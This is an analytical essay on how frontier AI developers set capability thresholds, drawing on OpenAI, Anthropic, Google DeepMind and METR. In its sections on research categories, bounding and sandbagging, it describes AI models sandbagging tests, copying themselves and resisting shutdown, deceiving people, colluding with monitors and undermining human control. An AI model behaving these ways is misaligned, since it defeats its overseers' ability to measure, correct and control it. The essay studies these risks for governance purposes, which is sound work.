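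Even good failure data can mislead if the analyst overlooks a connection between parts. HSE notes that a small sample of accident records can also mislead, while a large one may include accidents that developed differently from the one in question. It recommends combining numerical estimates with engineering judgement.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI has no dose-response curve. The closest equivalent to a harmless dose might be the most capable model already in wide use without a known catastrophe, but developers can't meaningfully divide its abilities by 100, as toxicologists do with a dose that was harmless in rats. A developer can set a safety buffer below a capability threshold, but it has no equivalent of the rat study to help it work out how large the buffer should be.

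People who misuse AI also adapt. A criminal who finds one route blocked can try another or combine the model with different tools, so an estimate based on last year's attackers may not hold for this year's. By contrast, a regulator who publishes a pump's failure rate does not make the pump fail more often.

The hazard from AI also changes with each new model. Lead was the same substance in 2010 as in 1999, so each new study added to a single body of evidence. A new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, in which case the predecessor's good safety record is weak evidence about the new model. Provisional AI thresholds would therefore need revising much faster than the WHO committee revised its value for lead.

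Limits on individual risk also work badly when one event could affect everyone. If each of 8 billion people faced a 1 in a million risk of death each year, HSE's guideline would class the risk to each person as broadly acceptable. That could mean 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a 1 in a million yearly chance that everyone dies at once. The expected number of deaths is the same, but few people would consider the two situations equivalent. HSE's 50-death criterion addresses this problem for industrial sites, but HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different types of risk. HSE also recognises that society may reject some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely.

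OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) describes a session near Paris on 7 February 2025 where nuclear and aviation representatives, AI developers and other experts discussed how frontier AI compares with the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants objected that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, with few past incidents and a wide range of uses. Koessler and colleagues had identified the last two problems. Other participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

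The reply shows that a field can start work on thresholds before it has a long record. But AI developers have no parts comparable to the pumps and valves that nuclear engineers could test separately to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, which could eventually provide some of the missing record.

The practice of reducing risk between two limits is easier to transfer, because a developer can compare the cost of two safeguards without knowing the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. The developer would still need some estimate of how much harm each safeguard prevents, or an agreed standard of good practice to follow. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle vague and think it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation.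 CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, argues for learning from how these industries organise risk management as a whole.

Participants at the Paris session thought thresholds were useful when someone could assess whether a system had crossed them, and said that governments and other outside organisations can also test capabilities. They favoured several kinds of test, including studies with human participants, which can reveal new risks as well as track known ones. They also wanted developers to reassess their thresholds regularly against a wide range of possible harms, partly to avoid groupthink about which dangers matter. Some warned against applying the same standard of evidence to every danger, because cybercrime was already an established problem while the risks from autonomous AI were much newer.

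## Flagging a hazard without setting a limit

A developer that suspects a capability is dangerous but has no reliable test for it can flag the hazard instead of setting a threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows for this by sorting dangerous capabilities into two groups.

The first group, the Tracked Categories, has thresholds. OpenAI tests for these capabilities at each release that the framework covers, and must add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The group consists of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. The second group, the Research Categories, contains five capabilities that OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. (The Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in a later update to its post are thresholds, despite the similar name.)

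### Five tests for a Tracked Category

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, including that it be "plausible", "measurable" and "severe". For example, a model might be able to guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known biological weapon. The risk is plausible if analysts can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm, such as a novice following the model's instructions to grow the agent and then releasing it. It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely track the potential for that harm. It is severe if the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

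The fourth test is whether the risk is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI counts the scale, the cost and the type of attacker as part of the outcome. The risk is therefore new because the novice could not have made the weapon in 2021, even though a state laboratory could have. Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

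This last test can exclude very large harms. Suppose AI models gave millions of people slightly bad advice about their pensions, causing $300 billion in losses over fifteen years. The damage would count as severe, but OpenAI would not have to track it because regulators would have years to notice the problem and correct it.

A capability that fails a test becomes a Research Category only if OpenAI believes that it could cause or contribute to severe harm and that it needs work now. OpenAI left persuasion out of both groups, for example, and handles it through other policies.

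OpenAI does not list which test each Research Category fails, but it gives two general reasons for classifying a capability as one. Some capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Other capabilities cause no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other dangers. For example, a model that deliberately fails its tests could hide an ability to design weapons.

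### The responses attached to each category

OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category.

| Research Category | Ability of concern | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment; decide on further measures as the category matures |
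| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than under real conditions, which makes the tests misleading | Use testing methods that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources in ways that together cause severe harm | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it, or sabotaging safeguards | If the model has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, require a case that the safeguards withstand this behaviour |
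| Nuclear and Radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one without detection | Heighten safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government |

Some of these responses are much stricter than others. The response for long-range autonomy can require a formal safeguards report before release. The report explains how severe harm could occur, what the company has done to prevent it and how well those measures work. In this case, it would have to cover misalignment, the possibility that the model itself pursues harmful aims its developer did not intend.

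But OpenAI does not specify how autonomous a model must be for this requirement to apply. The only stated trigger is a High or Critical rating in a Tracked Category, and that is unclear too. If a model reaches High only in biology, the entry for long-range autonomy appears to require a misalignment report, but OpenAI's main table requires only security controls and protection against misuse. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also calls these passages confusing and suggests that the report may be necessary only when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating.

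The response to sandbagging affects how OpenAI interprets its tests. Suppose a score of 50% on a hacking test would trigger closer assessment and a model scores 40%, but the testers see signs that it held back. If they estimate that it could have scored as much as 60%, they should use that figure, and the model needs a closer look. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI lists only one response for autonomous replication, which is to promote the category, and does not state what would lead it to do so. Until then, it commits only to the work it promises for all five categories: developing threat models, improving its measurements and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible".

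### Anthropic's entry for cyber operations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, flagged cyber operations in much the same way. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, then listed capabilities that "require significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards. The only one listed was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Version 2.1, issued six weeks earlier, used the same wording. The policy's change log records no change to the list in either version, which suggests that the list dates from version 2.0 of October 2024.

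Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know where the threshold should be or what safeguards it should trigger. It also thought that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It promised instead to consult experts, test its models before or after release and document any notable results. It would also consider giving different users different levels of access. It aimed to settle the threshold in a future version and, according to a footnote, hoped to publish updates about every six months.

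Anthropic addressed persuasion only in a footnote. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky and said it was consulting experts, but it thought the capability was not understood well enough to include in its commitments.

By July 2026 the list was gone. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyber operations or persuasion. It mentions manipulation only in connection with misalignment and automated research. There, Anthropic recommends that developers provide evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users, and consider whether a model could have tampered with the safety evidence.

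In the change log, Anthropic calls version 3.0, from February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention the cyber entry. Anthropic can still assess cyber risks in the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months. It must explain in them how it chose which catastrophic risks to cover, but it is required to cover only the threats in its table. Cyber operations therefore went from a named subject of investigation to an optional one, and Anthropic did not set a threshold in the policy or explain there why none was needed.

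### What a flag achieves

Studying a flagged hazard can show that it is really several hazards. OpenAI divided its former Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because it saw a distinct and plausible danger of AI progress becoming too fast to control. The other two became Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. Nuclear and radiological weapons also moved from a tracked category to a Research Category, so three of the five Research Categories cover hazards that OpenAI had previously tracked.

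Tests for a flagged capability can be useful before the capability has a threshold. For example, OpenAI can use tests of long-range autonomy to argue that a model lacks the autonomy it would need to cause harm by itself. A mistake in those tests could therefore undermine the safety case for a model with dangerous hacking skills.

A flag also leaves a public record. For example, outsiders can read in older versions of Anthropic's policy that it once planned to develop a cyber threshold. A company that studied the hazard only in private could drop the work without outsiders noticing.

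### What a flag leaves open

Suppose success on a new test for a Research Category rises from 10% to 70% between one OpenAI model and the next. If this were a Tracked Category, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, would assess whether the model had reached a threshold. A High rating would require safeguards before release. A Critical rating, like Astra's for cybersecurity, would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

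In a Research Category, the same result goes to the group as part of a periodic review. The group considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change to the framework or to internal practice, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI doesn't say how often these reviews happen or what counts as enough evidence, and nothing in the procedure would stop it from releasing the model in the meantime.

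OpenAI promises to review the whole framework at least once a year, but a review can end without any change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company plans to revise the framework, does not mention the Research Categories.

Outsiders may also learn little about the results. OpenAI commits to publishing its capability tests for Tracked Categories at major releases, but for Research Categories it promises only summaries, where feasible. The online critique welcomes the new categories but notes this gap and that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure these capabilities.

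The research also depends on having people to do it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Readers can't easily tell from the framework who is right, because it sets no minimum staffing or funding for work on the Research Categories.

### The objection to requiring measurement

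The measurability test can keep the least understood hazards out of the binding part of a framework. A nuclear weapon could clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for nuclear capabilities, largely because the company cannot study them properly. Lack of knowledge is a poor reason for weaker precautions. Britain's workplace safety regulator does nearly the opposite by treating a suspected carcinogen as if it did cause cancer.

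The criterion may also give a company a reason to neglect evaluations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". Evaluations mature when someone funds their development, and much of that decision lies with the company that a new threshold would restrict. There is no evidence that OpenAI has neglected an evaluation for this reason, but its framework has no safeguard against it.

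Some hazards are hard to measure because the capability being tested can distort the results. For example, a model that is good at sandbagging may also score low on tests for sandbagging. It may therefore become harder to meet the standard of evidence for tracking the problem as it grows more serious.

The counterargument is that a threshold doesn't constrain a company if nobody can measure it. Suppose a company promised to stop development if a model became "dangerously manipulative" but had no test for it. After each training run, executives with a product to sell would decide whether the description applied, and no outsider could show they were wrong. OpenAI's previous framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. According to the online critique, the category never made sense and OpenAI ignored it.

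Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a threshold even when a company tries to be precise. The company would consider the threshold met if, among other conditions, AI progress ran at double its previous rate and automation was a plausible cause. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not count even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

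A measure chosen because it is easy to take can miss gains in capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026), an article on a Greek news site, described a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Roughly speaking, a model that gives the correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different developers' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests, which would help only if those tests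 detect what perplexity misses.

The reply is a good argument against writing a threshold before anyone can test for it, but a much weaker one for having no obligations at all. A company can commit to a deadline or a precaution even if it cannot measure the capability.

### How to make a flag stronger

A flag could include a date by which the company must publish its findings and decide whether to set a threshold. Anthropic already sets dates for other safety work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records its February 2026 goal of building an internal system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses, and the target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success, but reported that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026.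 The company graded its own work and does not treat such goals as hard commitments, but outsiders knew what it had promised and when to ask about it.

A review date has more force if missing it has a consequence. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. A similar rule for a flagged hazard could require a specified precaution whenever the review date passed without an adequate test.

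For the cyber entry of May 2025, the rule might have given Anthropic six months to publish a test and a proposed threshold. If Anthropic missed the November deadline, it would have had to limit its models' most advanced hacking abilities to vetted customers. Anthropic had already said it would consider tiered access, and the rule would have made that the default. The deadline would also have come three months before Anthropic rewrote the policy. A flag could state in advance what evidence would justify setting a full threshold for the capability, and require the company to explain publicly why it was removing an entry.

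Stronger flags have drawbacks. Restricting cyber abilities would also slow people who use them to find and fix security flaws, and a company might adopt a poor test just to meet a deadline. A company may also flag fewer hazards if it knows that every flag brings an automatic restriction. A milder default, such as publishing all test results for the capability, would reduce that temptation but give less protection if the hazard is real.

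## Bounding a hazard between a safe level and an unacceptable one

A developer that doesn't know exactly where a capability becomes dangerous may still know that one model is too weak to cause the harm and another is strong enough. Bounding uses those two judgements to set a lower and an upper level.

### Clearing a model by what it cannot do

The lower level depends on a rule-out argument. Suppose the threat is a novice who uses an AI model to make and release a biological weapon. The novice has to obtain an organism, grow it and release it. If the model can't help with growing it, and the novice can't manage that alone, the plan fails at that step however much the model helps with the others. The developer can then rule out this threat from the model without deciding how much help would be too much.

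Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this logic. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same reasoning to multiple-choice exams in biology and chemistry. The exams test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score helps to clear a model, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous.

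A model that lacks an ability can be judged safe on that basis only if the attacker cannot get the ability elsewhere, for example by hiring a technician or using a second model. That judgment also depends on who the attacker is. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained people working on chemical or biological threats, but that it helped less trained users minimally and sometimes hindered them. These results are good evidence about the risk from novices but much weaker evidence about the risk from trained chemists.

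Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore required more than a model failing its tests. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models and left no substantial risk untested. It had to check that the model failed because it lacked the skill, not because the test was broken. It also had to try to draw out the ability with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing.

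A developer can sometimes rule out a dangerous ability by showing that a model fails at an easier task. Anthropic accepted that a model had not reached the company's thresholds for automated AI research if it could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This saves effort while models are weak, but once a model passes the easier test, the developer has to test for the dangerous ability directly.

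### What a run of failures can establish

Suppose a model fails all 60 attempts at a necessary step. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. This equals 5% when p is about 4.9%, so 4.9% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate. For n failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

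| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The last column matters when an attacker can easily try again. A model that would probably succeed at least once in 20 tries could still fail 60 times in a row, so 60 failures don't prove that a model is incapable.

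The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts at one task often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results for AI agents (models that act through software tools), covers an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If 60 failures came from six runs at each of ten tasks, and all runs of a task always had the same result, the developer would effectively have ten independent trials and an upper limit of 26%.

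The tasks may not represent what an attacker would attempt. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges in the harder version of Google DeepMind's hacking test. Even if those challenges were a random sample of the relevant work, the upper limit on the model's success rate would be about 21%.

Elicitation is a more serious problem, because extra trials do not fix it. The 3/n rule accounts for chance when testing a model with a particular set of tools and instructions. If somebody builds better tools a month later, the success rate can rise well above the limit even if the original calculation was correct.

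OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get from a model. It tests with the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best software for giving the model tools and managing its steps. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, its testers should also try training it further. OpenAI still regards the abilities found in any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. Ruling out a dangerous capability requires a ceiling, so the developer has to add a margin for improvements it has not seen.

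Developers can also miss existing methods. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy changelog that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

The problem is smaller for automated AI research. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into using its models for this than it does, so it may also judge the models by how much they speed up its own work. It has no comparable record of how useful its models are to terrorists.

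### Google DeepMind's two levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, has two kinds of capability threshold. Critical Capability Levels, in use since the first version in 2024, mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. The new Tracked Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to "significant" but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post updated when version 3.1 came out, says the company introduced them to help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

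| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Capabilities covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; stealth and situational awareness | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research |
| Early warning | Tests of how close the model is | Tests, plus an alert threshold just below the level |
| Condition for external release | The company judges the remaining risk acceptable | The same, supported by a safety case, a written argument that others can assess |

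A model that reaches neither kind of level counts as acceptable for further development and release. A model that reaches an upper, critical level can still become acceptable if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind may also take into account that similar models with weaker safeguards are already public.

Only the weapons thresholds set both a lower and an upper level for the same ability. Both levels concern help for attackers with low to medium resources, but the lower one covers significant harm and the upper one severe harm. Google DeepMind doesn't state where significant harm becomes severe. Helping a small group poison dozens of people might count as significant and helping it kill thousands as severe, but the framework contains no such figures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the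 lower level but criticises the lack of a clear boundary between the two.

The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. The critical levels in the same part of the framework instead concern the ability to speed up or automate AI research. At the tracked level, the company must periodically assess the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, including when employees use it for sensitive internal work. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

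Because this level depends on what the company can rule out, a model can cross it without becoming more capable. If researchers discover that an old test was unreliable, a model they had placed below the level may move above it, and a better test could move it back. The same review calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has crossed the level.

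Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report cites an argument by Phuong and colleagues (2025) that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. In the company's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. These results suggest that it lacked the necessary abilities, although four stealth challenges are few for such an important conclusion. At the time, the company had no explicit rule for what results in this area would be acceptable.

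### How far below the limit to put the alert

An alert threshold has to leave enough room for a model's successors to improve before the developer tests again. Google DeepMind gives no figure for this safety buffer, but a developer can estimate how large it needs to be if the ability improves at a fairly steady rate.

METR's time horizons provide such a measure. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure measures the tasks' difficulty by how long they take people, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

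In this illustrative example, analysts have decided that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. Time horizons double every four months, and the developer tests every six months, so the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. Better elicitation could add another factor of 1.5. Together they make about 4.2, so:

alert threshold = 40 hours ÷ 4.2 ≈ 9.4 hours

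The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of progress and the time between tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Alert for a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6 months | 14 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 9.4 hours |
| 89 days | 6 months | 6.4 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 15.9 hours |

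Testing twice as often lets the developer set the alert much closer to the limit, which reduces false alarms. But each round takes effort, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to run and check a single evaluation.

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 9.4-hour alert is below that level, but the 40-hour limit is far above it. A developer could therefore use these tests to tell whether a model had reached the alert, but not whether it had reached the limit.

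Results can be very uncertain even near the alert. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In the example, a model with that result could be below the alert, in the buffer or well past the limit. Results also depend on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% correction could move a reading from 10 hours, just above the alert, to 8 hours, just below it, with no change in the model.

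A developer who sets a limit in hours also has to specify the type of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 24 minutes to an hour on those tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If a threat model combines several kinds of work, the developer needs to know which one would limit an attacker.

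Forecasts of progress can also be badly wrong. The research project *Think Fast* predicted that models answering without written reasoning would pass a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post using the project's tests, estimated that OpenAI's Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. A buffer based on the earlier forecast would have been far too small.

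Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to scaling a model up sixfold, but the company later admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this. It could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the danger minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

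### Treating an uncertain model as over the line

When the evidence does not show which side of a threshold a model is on, the developer needs a default. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic's default was to treat the model as above the threshold, apply the next set of safeguards (ASL-3), and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because Claude Opus 4 did better on the tests than earlier models, Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" such help. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the safeguards it was activating, and that it might remove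 or adjust them if it later concluded the model was below the threshold.

The company added automatic filters that scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. The filters required moderate extra computing power and could sometimes block a legitimate question. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them out at that speed would take a long time, which gives staff a better chance of noticing the theft.

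OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI rates a system High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI's framework did not require that choice, because it has no default for inconclusive evidence. The company's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or ask for more research.

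Google DeepMind labels such cases "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (its abbreviation for a critical level) and applies safeguards to any model that receives the label. The company at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning. Google DeepMind had by then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm, so the difference may come from the change in framework and not from a less capable model.

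The main advantage of treating uncertain models as dangerous is that it gives the company, which can improve poor evidence, a reason to do so. The disadvantage is that people may face unnecessary restrictions. For Claude Opus 4 that burden was fairly small, because the filters were narrow and Anthropic could remove them. It would be much larger for a threshold that requires a company to stop development, and executives would be under more pressure to find the evidence good enough.

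Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher shows how the default can weaken. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model could sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That report covers some of the same material as the case Anthropic would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold, so the public got part of the protection. But the company made the final judgement itself.

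### When the two levels stop helping

To bound a model's ability, testers need tasks the model can do and harder ones it can't. Google DeepMind had both when it tested Gemini 3 Pro's hacking skills. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test and none of the 13 in the second. Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold, but the second result supported the conclusion that it remained below the critical level. Once a model solves nearly everything in the second version too, the test can establish only a lower bound on its ability. METR had this problem when Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks.

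New tasks help, but long ones are expensive to write and test on people. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, before it enlarged its collection. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar material, even by accident. The score would then be a poor guide to the model's performance on other tasks of the same length.

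A model that recognises a test can instead do worse than it would in real use. If it deliberately failed 30 of 60 attempts, only the other 30 would be evidence of its ability, and the upper limit would rise from 5% to about 10%. If it deliberately failed all 60, the results would establish no upper limit. Testers usually don't know how many of the failures were deliberate.

The gap between the levels can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose a developer is confident that a model with a 2-hour horizon is safe and one with a 400-hour horizon is not. If horizons double every four months, models will take about two and a half years to go from the first level to the second. During that time, the levels would not help the developer distinguish a fairly safe model from a fairly dangerous one. Anthropic foresaw something like this, noting that there might be "a substantial period" when it could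 not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

A wide gap causes less trouble if the developer has duties inside it, as British employers do between HSE's two risk limits. Google DeepMind's tracked levels create some duties, since a model that reaches one needs safeguards in proportion to the risk. For cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, which have no tracked levels, the company promises to make a response plan when a model reaches the alert threshold. But if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but the framework does not require the company to announce the change.

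### Training compute as an outer bound

Regulators can use training compute as a much coarser bound before anyone tests a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB-53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of smaller models are usually exempt from the extra duties.

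Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a relative threshold using "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more calculations. A model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested needed a full assessment. For example, it might have used twice as many calculations, with better methods making each one twice as useful. Anthropic also reassessed a model after six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation. It counted these improvements in months because it could not measure them precisely.

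The same policy treated a model's effective compute as an upper bound if the model needed stronger security than Anthropic had. The company would not train another model with as much effective compute or more until that security was in place.

Better training methods can quickly make a fixed compute threshold less effective. If training became three times as efficient each year, an ability that needs 10^25 calculations today would need only about 10^24 in two years, and a model with that ability would be well below the EU's threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but then they would have to examine more and more harmless models.

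## Setting a provisional threshold

A developer that has identified a safe capability level and an unacceptable one still has no rule for models that fall between them. It can set a provisional threshold in that range, publish it before anyone can show that it is correct, and revise it as evidence comes in.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

Much of the thinking behind such triggers comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of company safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot to September of that year. Karnofsky explained the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

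Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers an if-then commitment a tripwire. If the safeguards aren't ready when a model reaches it, the developer delays the model. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires safeguards soon if that AI arrives next year and little more than some testing if it is fifty years away.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires. A tripwire capability needs a plausible threat model, a description precise enough to guide the design of a test, and some prospect of arriving fairly soon. The safeguards it triggers should be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones without waiting. Without safeguards, the threat should also have a "substantial" likelihood of causing a catastrophe that costs more than $10 billion, or a "nontrivial"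 likelihood of one above $100 billion. The criteria don't assign a probability to either term.

The damage criterion can exclude abilities that sound alarming. AI that helps criminals commit large-scale fraud might not meet it, because the first incidents could push banks to invest in better detection before the losses grew very large. Of the six abilities on the list, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion and one concerns automated AI research.

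Karnofsky offered the list as a starting point, based on conversations with specialists and rough estimates of damage. He thought the case for the cyber entries was probably weaker than for some of the others. Less than two years later, OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, through whom he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

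### From a scenario to a number

The table gives a complete provisional threshold for one scenario. The attacker and the safeguards follow an example in the Carnegie Endowment primer, but the test, the scores and the review terms are invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choose a harm scenario | Someone with a college education, $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise has more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon |
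| Find the smallest set of abilities | Guiding this person through the hardest steps and working out what went wrong when one fails |
| Pick a test | 100 troubleshooting questions about a harmless substitute task; experts average 80 and novices with a search engine average 30 |
| Subtract a margin | Set the threshold at 55 |
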